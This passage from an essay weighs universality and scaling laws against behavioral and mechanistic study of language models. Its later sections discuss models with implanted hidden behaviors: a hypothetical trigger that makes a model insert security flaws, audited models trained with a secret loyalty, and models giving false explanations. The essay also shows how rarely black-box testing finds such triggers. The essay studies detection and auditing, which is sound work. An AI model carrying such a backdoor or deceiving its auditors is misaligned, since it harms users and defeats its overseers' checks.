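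A gap of 0.15 is much milder than the phone-book failure, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only 14%. Over ten tokens, though, the same gap would reduce the chance of a perfect copy to about 22% of the transformer's.

### Keeping track of changes

Some tasks require a model to follow a series of changes. In the shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups repeatedly, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long series of swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that Mamba and similar models have nearly the same limitation, even though they are recurrent and seem well suited to the task because they update their state at every step. It also shows that a small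 change to their design removes the limitation.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested such a change in the gated DeltaNet, which multiplies its state by a matrix at every token. In the original design, an update that mixes two stored values can at most average them, which destroys the information about which was which. Doubling one term in the formula lets the network swap them instead:

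$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the doubled term, a small recurrent network tracked five variables almost perfectly through the longest series of updates tested. Without it, accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A transformer's accuracy also fell quickly as the series got longer. But the transformer was nearly perfect at looking up one entry in a list of 128 ones and zeros, while the recurrent network was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A hybrid network with both kinds of layer did well on both tasks.

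Architectures fall into different groups depending on the ability tested. Mamba behaves like transformers on tasks that require tracking changes, but like other recurrent networks on copying tasks.

Their scaling exponents do not reveal these differences. Merrill and colleagues fitted the standard loss law to all three designs and got data exponents of 0.213 for the transformer, 0.219 for the hybrid and 0.227 for the recurrent network. The size exponents ranged from 0.183 to 0.252, but the uncertainties were too large to distinguish the designs. The exponents may still differ, but if they are equal, a universality class defined by exponents would contain both networks that can track changes and networks that can't.

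### Rankings that change after pretraining

Most users care more about a model's performance on particular tasks than about its pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained ten architectures at several sizes, then fine-tuned them on language-understanding tests (GLUE and SuperGLUE) and on questions about short passages (SQuAD). The table shows four models with almost the same pretraining loss.

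| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.74 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolutions, scored almost the same as the standard design. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, did worse. The MLP-Mixer, which reads the input by combining tokens with weights that do not depend on what the tokens are, did much worse. Its GLUE score fell from 65.4 to 57.3 as it grew, while its pretraining loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61. Tay and colleagues note that SuperGLUE tasks generally require a model to relate two pieces of text. Convolutional networks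 can't do this directly, as attention can, and the Mixer may have the same weakness.

Smaller reversals also occur among recent designs, where the model with the lower loss can do worse on some tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers of width 2,048 and one with 256 layers of width 1,024. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on other tasks. Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters that ended pretraining with a loss of 2.14, against 2.17 for a comparable transformer. The hybrid was better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse at writing code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it was slightly ahead on code too.

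Differences this small could partly be due to the seed. They can also appear between models with the same architecture. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay during pretraining. A lower loss usually went with better downstream scores, but some models with similar losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse.

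### Scores that follow loss closely

For many ordinary tests, loss is a good guide. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints of language models, including transformers and Mamba. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and found that the two followed a simple law:

$$L_{\text{test}} = E_2 + K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_1)^{q}$$

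E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values the two kinds of loss can reach, and K and q are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, but switching from a transformer to Mamba or changing the model's size or learning rate hardly moved it. The table compares a Mamba model and a Llama transformer, each with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. The test loss is an average over five sets of questions.

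| Training text | Loss on that text, both models | Test loss, Mamba | Test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models with similar losses on the same training data will have closely matched test performance. This is fairly accurate for the averages but less so for single tests. In the first row, the losses on one set of science questions were 5.27 and 5.73, which means the typical probability of the correct answer differed by a factor of about 1.6.

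The result is consistent with Mamba's trouble with phone books, because these tests are mostly short questions about general knowledge and everyday situations. None requires a model to copy a long passage or follow a hundred updates. Researchers have shown that loss predicts average scores on questions like these, for models of a few common designs trained on the same text. But models with similar overall performance have differed in their individual answers, their resistance to shortcuts, and their ability to copy text and track changes.

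A simple bound helps explain why. Let R be a model's average loss above the irreducible floor. The expected loss in any kind of context can't be below the floor for that context, so if a kind of context makes up a fraction p of the text, the model's excess loss there is at most R/p. Hoffmann and colleagues' model with 70 billion parameters has an R of about 0.16. For contexts that make up half the text, the excess is at most 0.32, which is a real constraint. For the phone digits, which make up one token in a thousand, the limit is 160, which is too high to be a useful constraint.

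Lowering that limit to 0.1 would require an R of 0.0001, which would take about 10¹⁸ times as much compute with the refitted exponents. A large model may well learn to copy phone numbers long before then, but its average loss would not guarantee it. For situations that never occur in the text, p is zero, so the loss does not limit what the model does, however low it is.

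## The argument for studying behavior without internal structure

Average loss reveals little about rare behavior, but researchers can test a model's behavior directly. Barez and colleagues define behavioral study as treating a model as a black box and examining its outputs on a finite set of test inputs. Some researchers think large models are best studied this way, or at a level well above neurons and circuits. Universality seems to support this view, because there is little reason to examine details that make no difference.

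### The case for starting with behavior

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing individual molecules. Both are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, so the most useful regularities should appear at a high level. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what a model does. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what those weights do, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.

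They also point to the track record of work on neurons and circuits. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the components they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Models also tend to behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components reveal little by themselves.

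Behavioral study can also reveal more than test scores do. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An outcome-based score rates them equally, but an observer can tell them apart by varying the situation and watching what they do. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) similarly recommends using methods from psychology and economics to predict how AI agents will behave in context. Researchers can run such tests on models whose weights are secret, and can reuse the tests when the architecture changes.

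This is a strong case for starting with behavior but a weaker one for studying only behavior, which most of these researchers don't recommend. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to read and edit patterns of activity across many neurons, and Cherep and colleagues call their program complementary to interpretability. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, propose a systematic catalog of behaviors partly to guide explanations of mechanisms. The argument from size also applies to behavioral summaries. Hendrycks and Hiscott acknowledge that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. A test score compresses a model even more than a circuit diagram does.

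### Four premises and a conclusion

For a particular property of a particular network, the argument from universality runs:

1. The property is one that the network's universality class fixes.
2. The differences between this network and those already studied are irrelevant in the technical sense, so their effects die away under repeated coarse-graining.
3. The networks are large enough for the limit to apply.
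4. An observer can identify the class from outside, without examining the network's weights, features or circuits.
5. Therefore, an observer can learn the property without examining them either.

The argument works for the critical exponent of a magnet whose symmetry is known. For networks, each premise is open to objection.

A universality class fixes exponents but leaves most other properties open, and users of a model rarely want to know an exponent. A defender could choose a narrower class whose members share more, as Guggenheim's fluids share an entire curve, but the conditions for membership would be stricter. At the extreme, a class of models that behave alike on every input would fix every behavior, but an observer would have to know how a model behaves before placing it in the class.

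The premise about irrelevant differences requires a rule for coarse-graining, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that networks have no agreed rule. Engineers can instead replace a component, retrain the model and see whether the exponent changes. Simon and colleagues add that behavior shared by many systems should depend mainly on the features they have in common. Both points are reasonable, but a replacement test covers only the differences someone tried and the quantity they measured. In a magnet, the growth rate of a perturbation under coarse-graining also applies to materials nobody has tested.

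A difference that hardly affects the loss may still determine some other property. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave a 70-billion-parameter model hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. One of their methods was to train it further on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior. This small change determines whether the model has the behavior.

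Many theorists base the premise about size on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. Nobody has made this precise or proved it, but some quantities stop changing much at small sizes. For example, with one way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates, the best learning rate hardly changes with width. Other quantities settle only in larger networks. Liu and Gore left the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, out of their fit for width and depth because they had not reached the expected regime.

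Rare events can also approach a limit much more slowly than averages do. The sum of 1,024 exponential variables is very nearly Gaussian near its mean, but the probability that it exceeds the mean by five standard deviations is about 3 times the Gaussian value, and at eight it is about 90 times. Likewise, a network could be large enough for a theory of its average loss to apply while its rarest behavior is still far from any limit.

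A developer knows a network's architecture and training data without inspecting its weights, but these may not be enough to identify its class, because no one has a reliable list of the design features that determine it. Measured exponents are a poor substitute because networks with similar exponents can differ in whether they copy text or track changes. A defender of the argument could add behavioral tests for those abilities, but they would help only with the abilities tested. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar warning from animal research, where failing to detect a capacity doesn't prove that the animal lacks it.

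### Planning a larger training run

Suppose a developer has trained models with up to 10²⁰ operations and can now train one with 10²⁴. The developer needs to choose the model's size and the amount of training text, and to predict the loss.

If Liu and Gore are right about the exponents, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. The new model should be 100 times as large and train on 100 times as much text. Its loss above the floor should fall to about 22% of its previous value (a factor of 10^(−4/6)).

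The class doesn't determine how many tokens the model should see per parameter. In Liu and Gore's formula, the best ratio is

$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{c_D}{c_N}\right)^3$$

where c_D and c_N are the coefficients of the data and size penalties. The developer can estimate both by fitting the final losses of the small runs. A 10% overestimate of c_D/c_N raises the calculated number of tokens per parameter by 33%, but such an error is cheap because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. According to the same formula, it wastes less than 1% of the compute. Even training on 60 tokens per parameter when 21 would be best, a gap as wide as that between Liu and Gore's estimates for Pythia and Farseer, wastes only about 10%.

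The premises hold fairly well here. If the theory is right, the class fixes the growth rule. The small and large models differ mainly in size, and the developer can check whether the small runs are large enough by forecasting the largest of them from the others. The architecture is known, and no step requires looking inside a network. But the plan hardly depends on universality, since the developer could estimate the exponents from these runs without assuming that other architectures share them.

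Universality matters more when the developer must choose between two designs. Suppose designs A and B have the same loss floor, and A's loss above it is 5% lower than B's at 10²⁰ operations. If they share an exponent, A stays ahead at every scale, so one comparison at small scale is enough. But if A's compute exponent is 0.10 and B's is 0.11, B catches up after a 170-fold increase in compute and is 4% ahead at 10²⁴ operations. The developer would need to compare the designs at several sizes before trusting the early result.

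### Looking for a rare harmful disposition

Now suppose the developer wants to know whether one particular model inserts a security flaw into code whenever a request contains a trigger, in this case a mention of a certain company.

The argument from universality fails at its first premise, because no known class determines whether a model has such a disposition. Two copies of a model can have the same architecture and size and nearly the same loss, even if a little extra training has made one of them insert the flaw. Any classification based on these properties would put both copies in the same class, so identifying the class correctly would not show which copy inserts the flaw. Making both models larger gives no reason to expect the effect of the extra training to fade.

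The developer can still test the model itself. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many randomly chosen prompts this takes. If a fraction ε of the test prompts contain the trigger, seeing it at least once with probability 1 − η requires about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

prompts. For a trigger that appears in one prompt per million, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3 million prompts, while 10,000 prompts give a chance of only 1%. The behavior could still be common in practice if the model's real users mention the company often.

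Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava proves that if the triggers are scattered at random among possible prompts, a tester who tries m prompts finds one with probability at most mε. But this is a worst case. A real trigger may well refer to something meaningful, such as a company or a date, and a tester can search likely categories.

Srivastava also gives a guarantee for testers who can look inside the model, but these testers may also sample inputs from real use, which makes the comparison with black-box testers uneven. If an internal detector correctly classifies 90% of both triggered and ordinary inputs, then by Srivastava's bound about 62,000 inputs from real use are enough to estimate the model's average harm to within 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95% confidence. If the harm is visible in the outputs, a black-box tester who could also sample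 from real use would need only about 740 inputs, by a standard statistical bound. In this case, access to real inputs matters more than access to the model's internals.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) gives the behavioral approach a better way to handle rare events. The method measures each query's probability of producing the behavior, even when that probability is small, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. The next values are about 2.7 and 1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 would have about a 1.7% chance. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict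 the greatest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

This method also applies universality, because Jones and colleagues assume that the riskiest queries follow the Gumbel class for maxima. That assumption gives them a theory of rare events, which a theory of average loss doesn't provide. But they also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to reveal the shape of the tail. A model that is harmless until it sees one specific phrase might seem safe on all 900 queries.

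*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts with the most severe outputs and generates variations whose outputs are at least as severe. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, behavior found after three stages has a probability of about one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long outputs. They caution that these estimates, which varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, do not measure how common the behavior is in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity to guide the search, which an all-or-nothing trigger might not provide.

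Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee finding what it hides. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI investigator make ten guesses about each one. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

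Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. An AI predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. If the model had learned to explain its rule honestly, asking it for reasons worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. If it gave no explanation or a false one, tracing how much each part of the input affected the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most other internal tools did not reliably help.

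These results suggest that behavioral tests are often a better use of an auditor's time than current internal tools. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results for deliberately implanted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. The results also don't support the argument from universality, because the investigators had to examine the particular model. Even the best tool missed 42% of the hidden behaviors, so a developer can't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that a model is safe.

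### Whether universality depends on looking inside

Liu and Gore derive their exponents from mechanisms inside the network, such as the softmax and superposition, so their theory is a poor argument that mechanisms don't need to be studied.

A defender of the argument can reply that a simplified model of these mechanisms is enough, just as the Ising model is enough to predict a fluid's critical exponent. Such a model doesn't require knowing which tokens are likely or what the superposed features represent. This is a good reply with respect to individual features and circuits.

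However, someone still has to check that real networks meet the simplified model's conditions, such as strong superposition. Liu and colleagues did this partly by looking inside trained models. New designs such as mixtures of experts will need similar checks, because Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay the same "if the underlying mechanisms are unchanged." A developer could test this from outside by training a series of models and fitting the exponents, but measuring the mechanisms in one or two models would probably take fewer resources and could help explain any change in the exponents. At most, then, universality reduces the necessary internal study to a few coarse measurements for each design.

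### When universality makes internal study more useful

The claim that features and circuits recur leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If the same circuit forms in many models, researchers who spend months understanding it in one model also learn something about the others. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that a precise account of what is universal in representations would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model applies to many more.

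Both inferences can be correct because they start from different claims. Shared exponents suggest that some details don't affect how loss scales, while shared circuits mean that the details are alike. If circuits did not recur, researchers would have to study each model separately. This would take more work, but it would be harder to replace with knowledge of other models.

Recurrence is more useful for finding what models have in common than for ruling out something unusual. If researchers fully examined ten randomly chosen models and found no circuit for deceiving users, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such models have one. A circuit someone deliberately trained into a single model might not appear in any other.

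In the June 2026 position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether mechanisms recur across seeds, model sizes and stages of training. Their example is the claim that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects." If a different neuron does this in another run, or later in the same run, the claim describes an accident of one network. Researchers should instead look for a level of description that stays the same across these changes.

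Studying the training process can also help show that a mechanism causes a behavior. In one experiment that Biderman and colleagues describe, language models suddenly developed internal representations of sentence structure, and their grammar later improved. The experimenters then changed when the representations appeared and confirmed that the representations led to the improvement. Comparison with untrained networks is another check, because sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in a network with random weights.

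Biderman and colleagues see value in macroscopic study. They regard scaling laws as a rare success because developers can now predict loss before training a model, and they want to predict capabilities, biases and safety as well. They also want to correct problems during training and eventually design training that reliably produces chosen properties. They acknowledge that engineers have made progress without such a theory, but argue that without one, engineers can't anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next.

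Extrapolating from smaller models may work better for some properties than for others. In an earlier study of memorization, a large model's own partly trained checkpoints were better than fully trained smaller models in the same family at predicting what the large model would eventually memorize.

Biderman and colleagues also point out that researchers looking for patterns across seeds treat differences between seeds as noise. This makes sense for estimating an exponent. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know about its unusual traits, including any that came from its seed.
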